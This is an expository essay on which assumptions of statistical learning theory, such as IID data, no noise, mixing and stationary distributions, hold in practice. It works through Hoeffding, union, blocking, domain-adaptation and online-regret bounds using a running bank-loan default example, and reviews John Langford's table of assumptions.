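# Which assumptions of learning theory hold in real problems, and how to judge them

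## The assumptions and the guarantees that rest on them

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule inferred from past examples will work on new ones. A typical theorem guarantees that, with a given number of examples, the learner's error will stay within a given margin with at least a given probability. Such a guarantee holds only where the theorem's assumptions hold. The proof may require the examples to be independent of one another, every label to be correct, or the true rule to have a simple form. In 2005 the machine learning researcher John Langford listed eleven such assumptions in a blog post, *Which Assumptions are Reasonable?*, and rated how reasonable each one is for real problems. Judging those ratings takes some knowledge of how the proofs use the assumptions.

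### Predicting which loans will default

A bank wants to predict whether a loan applicant will default. Its file on each past loan is an example, with an input (income, debts, payment history and so on) and a label (defaulted or repaid). A predictor, or hypothesis, is any rule that turns an input into a guess at the label. One predictor might guess that an applicant will default whenever their debts exceed half a year's income.

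The loss measures how bad a guess is. The simplest choice is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A real bank would weigh its mistakes unequally, since an unforeseen default usually costs more than turning away a good customer. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the similar example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire destroys a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm leads to a call-out costing 2,000 kroner. The argument below works for any loss between 0 and 1, so zero-one loss is sufficient here.

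The main idealisation is that there is one fixed distribution, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible loan file, and that each file is drawn from it independently. Such data are called independent and identically distributed, or IID. The risk of a predictor h, written R(h), is its average loss on the distribution, which under zero-one loss is the probability that h gets the next loan wrong. The bank cannot compute R(h) because it does not know the distribution, but it can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss on the n files it holds. The hypothesis class is the set of predictors the bank may choose from, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the one with the lowest empirical risk. Whether that is a good idea depends on how much R̂(h) can differ from R(h).

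### The guarantee for a finite class

We start with a single predictor h, which the bank chose before opening the files, and write Zᵢ for its loss on the i-th file. Every file comes from the distribution that defines the risk, so each Zᵢ has average R(h), and so does R̂(h). This step uses the "identically distributed" half of IID.

Being right on average does not prevent a particular sample from misleading. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it does, and the proof, as Seldin sets it out, is short. Pick any number λ > 0. The empirical risk exceeds the risk by at least ε exactly when exp(λ·Σ(Zᵢ − R(h))) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. Hence, writing E for the average over all possible samples,

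P(R̂(h) − R(h) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ(Z₁ − R(h))) × … × exp(λ(Zₙ − R(h)))].

If the files are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages. Seldin warns here that the proof fails without independence, and that for some dependent data the sample average never converges to the right value. For example, if all n files record loans to one household, which defaults on everything or on nothing, the n files carry about as much information as one.

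The rest is calculation. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, and a lemma of Hoeffding's then limits each factor to exp(λ²/8). The right-hand side is at most exp(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, and adding the two gives

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 loans.

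ERM, however, scores every predictor on the files before picking one. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. Among enough poor archers, somebody will hit the bullseye by luck. Each of 1,000 predictors may have up to a 5% chance of a misleading score on the 738 loans. That allows up to fifty misleading scores on average, and ERM favours the predictors with lucky scores.

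The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. For a class of M predictors,

P(some h in the class has |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2M·exp(−2nε²).

With M = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, n must be at least ln(2 × 1,000/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2,120 loans. That is less than three times the figure for one predictor. A million predictors would require about 3,500, because n grows only with the logarithm of M. Halving ε to 0.025 has a much larger effect, multiplying the 2,120 by four.

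The union bound needs no assumption about the data, but M has to count every predictor that the bank might have chosen. If analysts look through the files and then invent new predictors to fit them, the true class is larger than the official one. The class also has to be limited. Seldin imagines a learner that uses a student's ID number to predict whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, and that can assign either answer to any ID number. If the learner sees half the students, it can fit them perfectly but can only guess about the others, so its risk is at least one quarter. The theorem doesn't help here because, for a class this large, it allows a gap of more than 0.8 between risk and empirical risk.

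For the class of 1,000, the guarantee for ERM now follows in one line. Let ĥ be ERM's choice and h* the predictor in the class with the lowest risk. With 2,120 loans, and with probability at least 95%,

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 0.05 ≤ R̂(h*) + 0.05 ≤ R(h*) + 0.10.

The outer steps use the bound just proved, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. Wasserman (2015), in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, uses the same steps for the lasso, which fits linear predictors while limiting the total size of their coefficients. Wasserman calls the result assumption-free because it doesn't require the true relation to be linear. The label is slightly overstated, since the proof still applies Hoeffding's inequality to independent draws from one distribution. But it fits Wasserman's broader view that pure prediction needs few assumptions, while estimating parameters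 or causes needs many, often implausible ones.

The argument did not require the labels to be correct or consistent. Two applicants may have identical files, and one may default while the other repays. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that this generality requires nothing extra, since the distribution covers inputs and labels together. The bank's guarantee is relative to the best of its 1,000 predictors. If that predictor is wrong on 30% of loans, the one ERM chooses may be wrong on 40%.

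Once the bank uses the predictor, it needs one more assumption, that the next loans come from the same distribution as the old ones. Seldin lists this separately from the assumption that the sample is IID, and illustrates it with a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and applied to Twitter. Using a predictor can itself break the assumption. When a network operator reroutes traffic based on congestion forecasts, the forecasts stop being true, and a bank that refuses the applicants its predictor flags will soon have a different set of borrowers.

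### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. Unlike the guarantee above, it makes an assumption about the labels and takes computing time into account. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the definition. The learner is given a class of possible target functions, and one unknown function f in that class labels every example correctly. The inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, which can be any distribution. An algorithm PAC learns the class if, for every such distribution, every target f in the class and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor that disagrees with f with probability at most ε. The definition also limits the number of examples and the running time.

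For the bank, f might be a conjunction, an "and" of yes/no conditions: a borrower defaults exactly when he has no steady job and is already in arrears. With 20 yes/no attributes there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion, because each attribute can appear as it stands, appear negated, or be absent. Put that number into the finite-class formula and the requirement comes to only about 5,130 loans. (Since some conjunction is never wrong, sharper arguments make do with fewer.)

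Servedio gives reasons for each part of the model. Allowing any distribution minimizes assumptions about the environment. Testing on the distribution that supplied the examples reflects the idea that experience helps only in similar surroundings; an animal that has learned which plants to eat on the savannah may not know which to eat in a rain forest. The model assumes a simple target partly because random labels would leave nothing to learn, and partly because a learner with limited computing time cannot learn arbitrarily complex rules. The assumption that some predictor in the learner's class labels everything correctly is called "no noise", or the realizable case. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best predictor in the class, as the ERM guarantee did.

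### Predicting in sequence, and acting

If the bank revises its predictor after every loan, it is doing online prediction. In each round the learner makes a prediction, sees the true label and incurs a loss. Wasserman's version allows any sequence of labels, random or not. The guarantee concerns regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Regret can be small even when both losses are large. Langford concludes in the tutorial that the online model requires no assumptions and cannot be used to answer questions about future performance. Online-to-batch conversion turns the learner's successive predictors into one predictor with a risk guarantee, but that guarantee again requires assumptions about the data.

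Reinforcement learning covers problems in which decisions change what happens next. Say the bank manages a credit card account month by month. The state is the condition of the account, such as its balance, limit and missed payments. The action is what the bank does, such as raising the limit or offering a repayment plan. The reward is the month's profit or loss, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The bank has to plan as well as estimate, because a higher limit may bring in interest this year and a default the next. Some theorems depend on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state has almost no effect on the probabilities of the current state.

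### Langford's table

Langford's table lists assumptions in the sense of axioms, which one takes to be true but cannot verify. *Watchword*, another of Langford's posts, distinguishes axioms from a learner's preference for some solutions over others and from the "if" part of a theorem. A reader immediately objected that several of the table's entries look testable. The statistician Andrew Gelman has remarked that a guarantee implies an assumption. Online prediction is hard to reconcile with this, since its guarantee covers every possible sequence. In response, Langford's *Learning Theory, by assumption* ranks results from those with no assumptions to those with many. Results further down the list are stronger but apply to fewer problems.

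| Assumption | Analyses that use it | Verdict | Langford's reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID data | PAC, ERM, prediction bounds, statistics | Sometimes | Plausible for one physics dataset; unreasonable in markets and war |
| Independent data, not necessarily identically distributed | Online-to-batch conversion | More often than IID, but still only sometimes | Helps when a cyclic process generates the data |
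| Finite exchangeability (a finite set of examples is equally probable in any order) | As for IID | Sometimes | One can pay someone to classify a random part of a population |
| Inputs uniform on a sphere | PAC, active learning | No | Never observed in practice |
| Target is an "or", an "and" or a decision list | PAC | Sometimes | Rules of this form often predict tolerably |
| No noise | PAC, ERM | Rarely | The inputs usually leave the right answer ambiguous |
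| Monotone target | PAC-style | Often | Many natural problems seem to behave this way |
| Parity (xor) target | PAC | Occasionally | Langford was surprised to see it |
| Fast mixing | Reinforcement learning | Sometimes | Interactive processes often never mix |
| Known optimal state distribution | Reinforcement learning | Sometimes | People sometimes know what is going on |
| Small approximation error everywhere | Reinforcement learning | Rarely | Approximate policy iteration can behave oddly |

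Several terms in the table need defining. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. A decision list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. A monotone target either never falls or never rises as an input rises. For example, more debt, other things equal, never makes default less likely. A parity function depends on whether an odd number of chosen yes/no inputs are on, so flipping any one of them flips the answer. The "optimal state distribution" is how often a best policy visits each state. The last row concerns learners that estimate the long-run value of each state, and it requires the estimate to be close in every state, including those the learner has rarely seen. One such method, approximate policy iteration, alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using that estimate to improve the policy.

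Two of the entries under "analyses" are imprecise. The table lists ERM beside "no noise", but the ERM guarantee derived above also holds with noisy labels, and only the stronger results for ERM need a perfect predictor in the class. The table also lists online-to-batch conversion as needing only independence, but according to a footnote in Langford's tutorial, from the same year, such conversions always assume IID samples.

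The ratings, such as "often" and "rarely", are one researcher's judgement rather than frequencies over a defined collection of problems. The only dataset the post names is the physics data from the 2004 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, and its only support for the fast-mixing row is a remark that entropy always increases. Langford asked readers to disagree, and he did not hold firmly to the ratings himself. *All Models of Learning have Flaws*, a post from 2007, lists "Data isn't IID in practice anyways" among the faults of PAC learning, whereas the table had rated the IID assumption as holding "sometimes".

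Even the harsher view is not a reason to reject the methods. *Watchword* warns against concluding that a method designed for IID data will fail when the data are not IID, because it only may fail. In the tutorial, Langford uses the example of rain forecasting. The weather on different days is not quite independent, but he thinks independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are well separated. In the table, such cases are "almost IID", meaning that an analysis that assumes IID data still leads to the right intuitions.

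## Theory of dependent and drifting data

In the proof for the bank's loans, the empirical risk equals the true risk on average because the loans are identically distributed, and it stays close to that average because they are independent. Dropping each half of the IID assumption in turn shows what it contributes.

### Correlated examples

Suppose that every loan file comes from the same distribution, but that any two files are slightly correlated because all the borrowers live through the same economy. Let the losses of a fixed predictor h each have variance σ², and let every pair of losses have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

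Var(R̂(h)) = (σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent files, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated sample therefore estimates the risk as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent files would, a number called the effective sample size. With 10,000 files and a correlation of 0.01, the denominator is 100.99 and the effective sample size is about 99. Collecting more files hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. If the predictor is wrong half the time, its empirical risk will typically be off by 0.05, compared with 0.005 for independent files.

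A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in a single pair of files, but it greatly increases the variance of the average loss when each file shares it with 9,999 others. The increase is limited if correlation fades as files get further apart in time. For example, if losses one step apart have correlation 0.9, losses two steps apart 0.81, and so on, then one file's correlations with all the others add up to at most 18. The variance is then at most 19 times what it would be if the files were independent, so 10,000 files are worth at least 526 independent ones. Doubling the number of files roughly doubles that figure.

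### Mixing conditions and blocking

Theorems about time series usually assume that dependence on the past fades over time. The most common version of this assumption is β-mixing, which requires the coefficient β(k) to fall to zero as k grows. Here β(k) is the largest change that knowledge of the past makes to the probability of any event k or more steps later, averaged over all possible pasts. For simple Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the present one, *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the fact that β(k) shrinks exponentially, at a rate determined by the matrix of transition probabilities.

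A technique called blocking, which goes back to Sergei Bernstein in 1927 and which Bin Yu brought into learning theory in 1994, then recovers a guarantee. Put the n files in order of time and cut them into 2μ consecutive blocks of a files each. Take the odd-numbered blocks first. A gap of a files separates each from the next, so they are almost independent. Replacing them with fully independent blocks changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a). If the process is also stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on the date, each block's average loss has mean R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the μ block averages. The even-numbered blocks work the same way. The full average can be off by ε only if the odd or the even average is. For a class of M predictors,

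P(some h in the class has |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 4M·exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The bound uses the number of blocks in place of the number of files and adds a second term for the remaining dependence. In *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved a bound of this kind that also covers infinite classes.

Blocking can greatly increase the number of files the guarantee requires. Take the earlier class of 1,000 predictors, an accuracy of 0.05 and 95% confidence, and let β(k) be 0.9ᵏ. About 2,300 blocks of 124 files are enough for each half, or about 570,000 files in total, which is 270 times the 2,120 needed when files are independent. The variance calculation for similarly fading correlations suggested a factor of only 19, so much of the increase comes from the method of proof. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) avoids this increase for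 the square loss (the squared difference between prediction and outcome) by working with variances, which blocking affects less.

When dependence fades more slowly, reaching the same error takes more observations. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) treats coefficients that shrink like a power of the gap, β(k) ≤ k^(−ζ) with ζ above 4. In this case, T observations give the error rate of about T^η independent ones, where η = (ζ − 4)/(ζ + 2). With ζ = 10, η = 1/2, so up to constants a million observations give about the same error rate as a thousand independent ones.

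Blocking also requires an order in time, which data from a social network lack. In *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019) instead measure dependence by the influence of one example on another, defined as the most that changing the first can alter the probabilities of the second when all the rest stay fixed. Dobrushin's condition requires the influences on any one example to add up to less than 1. Under this condition, learning takes as many examples as in the IID case, up to logarithmic factors. If the total is even slightly above 1, the examples can be extremely dependent. To check the condition, an analyst would have to know how strongly friends or business partners affect one another, which is hard to estimate.

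All of these results still assume, in some form, that the data are identically distributed. Dagan and colleagues assume that every example has the same distribution, and Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, point out that work on mixing generally assumes stationarity, although Kuznetsov and Mohri (2017) extend mixing bounds to some non-stationary processes. If defaults rise year after year, the average over the blocks won't equal next year's risk, even if the blocks are independent.

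### When the distribution changes

Hoeffding's argument still holds if the files are independent but come from different distributions. The average of the product still equals the product of the averages, and the empirical risk stays close to the average of the risks that applied when each file arose. But the bank wants to know the risk on the next loan, which no amount of old data can determine without some link between the old distributions and the new one.

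Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, supply such a link for two distributions. Suppose the bank has lent in one country for years (the source) and now opens branches in another (the target), where it has application forms but no repayment records yet. Write R_S and R_T for a predictor's risk in the source and the target. For every h in the class,

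R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares the distributions of inputs in the two countries. Any two predictors in the class disagree on some set of possible applicants, and d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of such a set in the two countries. The joint error λ, which also depends on the labels, is the smallest value of R_S(h) + R_T(h) that a single predictor h in the class achieves.

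To prove the bound, let h* be the predictor that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of d, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Since the source and target errors of h* add up to λ, the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d + λ.

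The bank can estimate R_S(h) from its old files. It can estimate d from the application forms alone, by training a classifier to tell which country a form comes from. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. The allowance for sampling error in d depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Even with 100,000 forms from each country and a VC dimension of 10, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 0.2.

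λ can't be determined from the forms. Suppose that in both countries the same applicants carry heavy debts, but that in the second the government guarantees those debts and the heavy borrowers always repay. The forms would be the same without the guarantee, so only repayment records could show the difference. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the usual practice as assuming that the corresponding term in its bound is low and neglecting it. That assumption can fail when a method transforms the inputs until the two domains look alike, because this reduces d but can raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the features from one such method had a much higher joint error than those of an ordinary pre-trained image network.

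*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can get round the problem. In its example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each predictor outputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The source contains only odd multiples of a tiny step, all labelled 0. The target contains only even multiples, labelled either all 1 or all 0. Every interval holds nearly the same share of the source points as of the target points, so d is close to zero. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which are the same in both cases. Whatever predictor it returns, the error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case the error is at least one half with probability at least one half. This holds for any algorithm and any amount of such data, although a perfect cut-off exists in each case.

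The example also trivially satisfies covariate shift, a popular assumption that a given input has the same label probabilities in both domains, because no input occurs in both. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either if d is large. A guarantee requires both d and λ to be small, and covariate shift adds nothing once they are.

A common remedy is to give more weight to the source examples that resemble the target, which can help or hurt. In one example, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, and the target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. ERM on the unweighted source data predicts 1 below a cut-off at 0.7 and 0 above it, so it predicts 0 throughout the target, while ERM on the reweighted data predicts 1 there. If the target labels are 1, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to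 zero, but if they are 0, it raises the error from zero to 100%.

These constructions are deliberately contrived, and Ben-David and colleagues grant that adaptation works in practice. Few lenders expect an extra krone of income to turn a safe borrower into a bad one. But that expectation is another assumption about labels in the new country, and the bank needs a random sample of outcomes to confirm it, because forms alone cannot. By the calculation for a single predictor, 738 repayment records from the new country would be enough to estimate the target risk of an already chosen predictor to within 0.05, without using d or λ. However, the bank may have to wait years for those records.

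### Labelling a random part of a fixed population

Sometimes the bank only needs to know about loans it already has. Suppose it holds 50,000 old files without usable outcomes and pays a clerk to trace a random 2,120 of them. The draws are dependent, because each defaulter the clerk finds leaves fewer among the rest. But they are exchangeable (equally probable in any order), the weaker condition that Langford's table lists separately. Any two draws from a population of N have correlation −1/(N − 1). Putting this into the formula for correlated examples gives the sample average a variance of (σ²/n)·(N − n)/(N − 1), slightly below that for independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for such draws, so the bank still gets its guarantee for all 1,000 predictors, now about their average loss on the 50,000 files.

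Here the bank makes the files exchangeable by choosing them at random, regardless of how the loans came about. When statisticians haven't chosen the data themselves, they can still test exchangeability, within limits.

The loans with a correlation of 0.01 are also exchangeable, but how much information they provide depends on the question. For estimating average losses over all the economies the bank might face, 10,000 of them provide only as much information as 99 independent loans. For predicting losses on other loans from the same economy, they count in full, because the shared influence affects both groups equally. De Finetti's theorem, which Dawid and Tewari mention, generalizes this. An infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were first chosen at random and the sequence were then drawn IID from it.

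Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, prove a guarantee for finite populations that covers infinite classes and makes no use of probability at all. Take a set of l + k examples with yes/no labels, and a class with VC dimension v. Consider every possible way to pick l of them for training. The proportion of picks for which some predictor's error rate on the remaining k differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

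9 · (2l)^v / v! · exp(−ε²l/4),

provided that k ≥ l > 2/ε. The proof adapts a standard argument of Vladimir Vapnik's. Imagine setting aside l of the remaining examples as a test set. If some predictor's training error misrepresents its error on the rest by more than ε, then at least half of the possible test sets reveal a gap of more than ε/2 between test and training error. It is then enough to count the ways of splitting 2l examples that produce such a gap.

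For cut-offs on a single number, where v = 1, about 25,700 training examples bring the proportion below 5% at ε = 0.05. This is a proportion of picks, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the bank will get. Treating the proportion as a probability requires assuming that all picks are equally probable, which Höltgen and Williamson describe as an additional assumption.

### Samples that nobody drew at random

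Most large datasets contain whatever somebody happened to record. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Let a population have N members, of which the sample contains n, and let f = n/N. Let G be the quantity of interest, with standard deviation σ over the population, and let ρ be the correlation, across all N members, between G and a variable that is 1 for members in the sample and 0 for the rest. Then

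sample mean − population mean = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

The formula follows from algebra. Its left-hand side equals the covariance between G and inclusion, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of inclusion is √(f(1 − f)). The formula requires the recorded values of G to be accurate, but it makes no assumption about probability.

For a learner, G can be a predictor's loss on each loan file. Suppose the bank knows the outcomes of 100,000 out of 10 million loans, the correlation is 0.005, and σ is 0.5, as for a predictor that is wrong half the time. The error in the predictor's empirical risk is then 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 0.025, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 400 loans. A tiny bias is enough to produce this error, with the bank knowing the outcomes of 1.05% of the loans that the predictor gets wrong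 and 0.95% of those it gets right.

Random sampling keeps ρ near 1/√N, which is about 0.0003 for 10 million loans. If ρ stays fixed at a larger value, then as the population grows, the error also grows relative to that of a random sample of equal size. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. His main example is the 2016 American presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2,300,000 people, are about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random. Conventional confidence intervals for 2,300,000 answers would be extremely narrow and would almost certainly miss the true value.

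The correlation, like λ, depends on outcomes missing from the sample, so the formula is more useful for diagnosing an error than for correcting it. The formula also describes one predictor at a time, whereas ERM compares many and favours those whose mistakes fall on files the bank does not have.

### Whether social data have a true distribution

Every guarantee about risk refers to a distribution that generated the data. In the revised version of their paper, which appeared in 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Höltgen and Williamson argue that no such distribution exists for data about people. They accept the idea for roulette wheels and random number generators, whose frequencies stay stable whatever else one learns about them.

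Their first argument is about what the true distribution could be. The natural candidate is the record of everyone in the population, which requires someone to decide which years and places the population covers. They trained pairs of models on American census data on income, one model on the latest year and the other on the latest four years. The two had nearly the same accuracy on the following year, but about 10% of individual predictions differed by at least ten percentage points.

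Their second argument uses loans. Suppose that only three of millions of borrowers share a very favourable profile, with a high income and much else in order, and two of them defaulted. On the population view, the true probability of default for this profile is two thirds. No sensible lender would want to learn that number, because one more borrower could change it drastically. A good predictor would follow the general pattern that high earners repay. The usual theory also allows the same person to appear again in later draws, but past borrowers do not come back as new cases.

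They add that the fiction is harmful. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying it "follows the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If there are no real chances to follow, the service has to justify its choice of data, attributes and loss function. Other researchers they cite found models for credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis that performed almost equally well overall, but whose predictions for individual people differed by 20 to 40 percentage points.

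Their own theorem supports keeping the idealisation. As the number of remaining examples grows without limit, the theorem becomes Vapnik's result for a distribution, and they say that the change of framework leaves classical theory almost unaltered. A theorist can then treat the distribution as a convenient stand-in for a very large population. The ERM guarantee also concerns average loss, so it doesn't depend on finding the true probability for a rare profile. This is consistent with the census experiment, where the average was stable even though individual predictions were not.

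The finite version also doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is inferring from past cases to future ones. A lender wants to know about future borrowers, but nobody can draw a random sample from a population that includes them. The theorem implies that for most ways of dividing past and future borrowers into two groups, one group would be a good guide to the other. But the actual division is by date, and if conditions change, it is one of the exceptions. The lender therefore still has to assume some stability over time, whether in a distribution or in a population.

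Dropping such assumptions altogether makes some simple classes unlearnable. Dawid and Tewari define learning for arbitrary processes, with any dependence and any drift, and prove that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is learnable in online prediction against every possible sequence. Cut-offs on a single number are among the easiest classes to learn from IID data, but they are not learnable in this sense. Höltgen and Williamson's objection is therefore stronger against reading a prediction as somebody's real risk than against using a distribution to derive a bound on average error.

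## Theory of online prediction and of data chosen by an opponent

The theory of online prediction does not assume that cases are drawn from a distribution. They may come from a stable process, a drifting one, or an opponent who wants the learner to fail. The goal is weaker, since the guarantee only compares the learner's record with the records of other predictors on the same sequence.

### Regret and weighted experts

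Suppose the bank has 100 scoring rules, which the literature calls experts. In each round, every expert gives a probability that the next borrower will default. The bank combines these into its own forecast p and then learns the outcome y, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The loss is |p − y|, which is the bank's chance of a mistake if it predicts either default or repayment at random, choosing default with probability p.

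In *How to Use Expert Advice*, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) analyse this game for every possible sequence of outcomes. They point out that a worst-case limit on the loss itself would be useless, since nobody can beat guessing when the outcomes look like coin tosses. The experts can't beat guessing on such a sequence either, so the bank tries to keep its regret relative to the best expert small.

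A simple method is to give each expert the weight exp(−η × its total loss so far), for some η > 0, and to forecast the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Because y is 0 or 1, the bank's loss in each round is then the weighted average of the experts' losses. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at N for N experts. In each round, W shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). By the lemma of Hoeffding's used earlier, this factor is at most exp(−η × (bank's loss) + η²/8). If the bank's total loss after T rounds is L and the best expert's is L*, then

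exp(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

The left-hand inequality holds because the best expert's weight is part of the sum. Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8, and the best choice of η, √(8 ln(N)/T), gives

regret ≤ √(T · ln(N)/2).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 152, or 0.015 a round, on any sequence. The proof applies Hoeffding's lemma to an average over the bank's own weights, so it needs no probabilities for the data. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved nearly the same bound for a related method. They also showed that no algorithm can improve the constant in the square-root term when N and T are both large.

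However, the bank has to predict with probabilities. If it must answer yes or no and the opponent can see the answer before choosing the outcome, the opponent can make the bank wrong in all T rounds. One of the two experts "always default" and "always repay" is right at least half the time, so the bank's regret is at least T/2. When the bank predicts with a probability p, the opponent may see p but not the coin toss that turns it into an answer.

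### Online-to-batch conversion

A learner that does well on every sequence should also do well on random data. Online-to-batch conversion makes this precise. Nick Littlestone's 1989 version ran an online learner and tested each predictor it produced on a separate validation set. *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004) does without the extra set, because an online learner already tests each predictor on the next example before updating on it.

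Let hₜ be the predictor used in round t. It depends only on the first t − 1 examples, so example t is a fair test of it. Write Vₜ for the risk of hₜ minus its loss on example t. If the examples are IID, Vₜ has mean zero whatever the earlier examples were. The running total of the Vₜ is then called a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

The Vₜ are not independent, since early examples influence later predictors, so Hoeffding's product does not split up as it did before. But one can take the factors in reverse order. Given everything before the last round, the average of exp(λVₙ) is at most exp(λ²/8), whatever happened earlier. Taking that factor out leaves the same problem with n − 1 rounds. Repeating the step gives

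P(average risk of h₁, …, hₙ ≥ average online loss + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Blum, Kalai and Langford prove this form of the inequality in *Beating the Hold-Out* and credit Littlestone with the basic argument. With 10,000 loans and 95% confidence, its ε is 0.012. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile use a standard martingale inequality whose margin is twice as wide.

The regret bound gives a guarantee relative to the best of the 100 scoring rules. The average risk exceeds the average online loss by at most 0.012, the online loss exceeds that of the best rule in hindsight by at most 0.015, and sampling error in the best rule's observed loss adds another 0.012. With probability at least 90%, the average risk is therefore within 0.040 of the lowest risk among the 100. On IID data, this is almost as good as the 0.039 that the earlier argument gives for ERM at the same confidence, and the regret bound holds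 on any data.

The bank still needs a single predictor. It can pick one of the n at random, or average their forecasts if the loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average forecast is at most the average of the individual losses. The last of the n predictors has no guarantee of its own. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) gives a selection rule that never does worse than a random pick and does much better when risks vary widely over the first half of the run.

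Blum, Kalai and Langford use the same idea for evaluation and call the method progressive validation. The learner predicts each test example, records the loss and then adds the example to its training data. The error estimate satisfies the same Hoeffding bound as an ordinary test set of that size, but the learner trains on more data. In their experiment, one of 1,000 yes/no features determined the label, and each new example ruled out about half of the wrong features that remained. In theory, error should fall sharply after about ten examples, so progressive validation on ten examples produced much better predictors than setting the ten aside.

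### Independent examples from changing distributions

The proof also shows why Langford's table lists only independence as an assumption here, while the tutorial assumes IID samples. Suppose each example is drawn independently of the earlier ones but from its own distribution. The inequality still holds if the risk of each hₜ is measured on the distribution of round t, and it then bounds the average of those risks. The "identically distributed" part of IID matters when the bank uses one of these predictors on other loans.

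Suppose the bank makes 100 loans a day, weekday borrowers always repay, and weekend borrowers always default. A learner that predicts each loan will turn out like the last one is wrong twice in a week's 700 loans. But for each loan it used one of two fixed predictors, "always repay" or "always default", and a predictor picked at random from the 700 it used is wrong on about 41% of the week's loans on average. With IID data, such a large gap between the two error rates would be extremely improbable.

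When the cycle repeats, the bank can recover a guarantee in two ways. It can pick one of its past Saturday predictors at random and use it next Saturday. Or it can update only at the end of each week, so that each predictor is used on all seven days. The inequality then limits risk under the average of the weekday and weekend distributions, weighted by the number of days. ERM over a fixed class has this second guarantee even without weekly updates, because its empirical risk stays close to the average of the past risks. A predictor that is wrong on 10% of weekday loans and 31% of weekend loans has an average risk of 16%. That figure is useful for a branch with the same weekly pattern, but it understates the risk for one that opens only at weekends.

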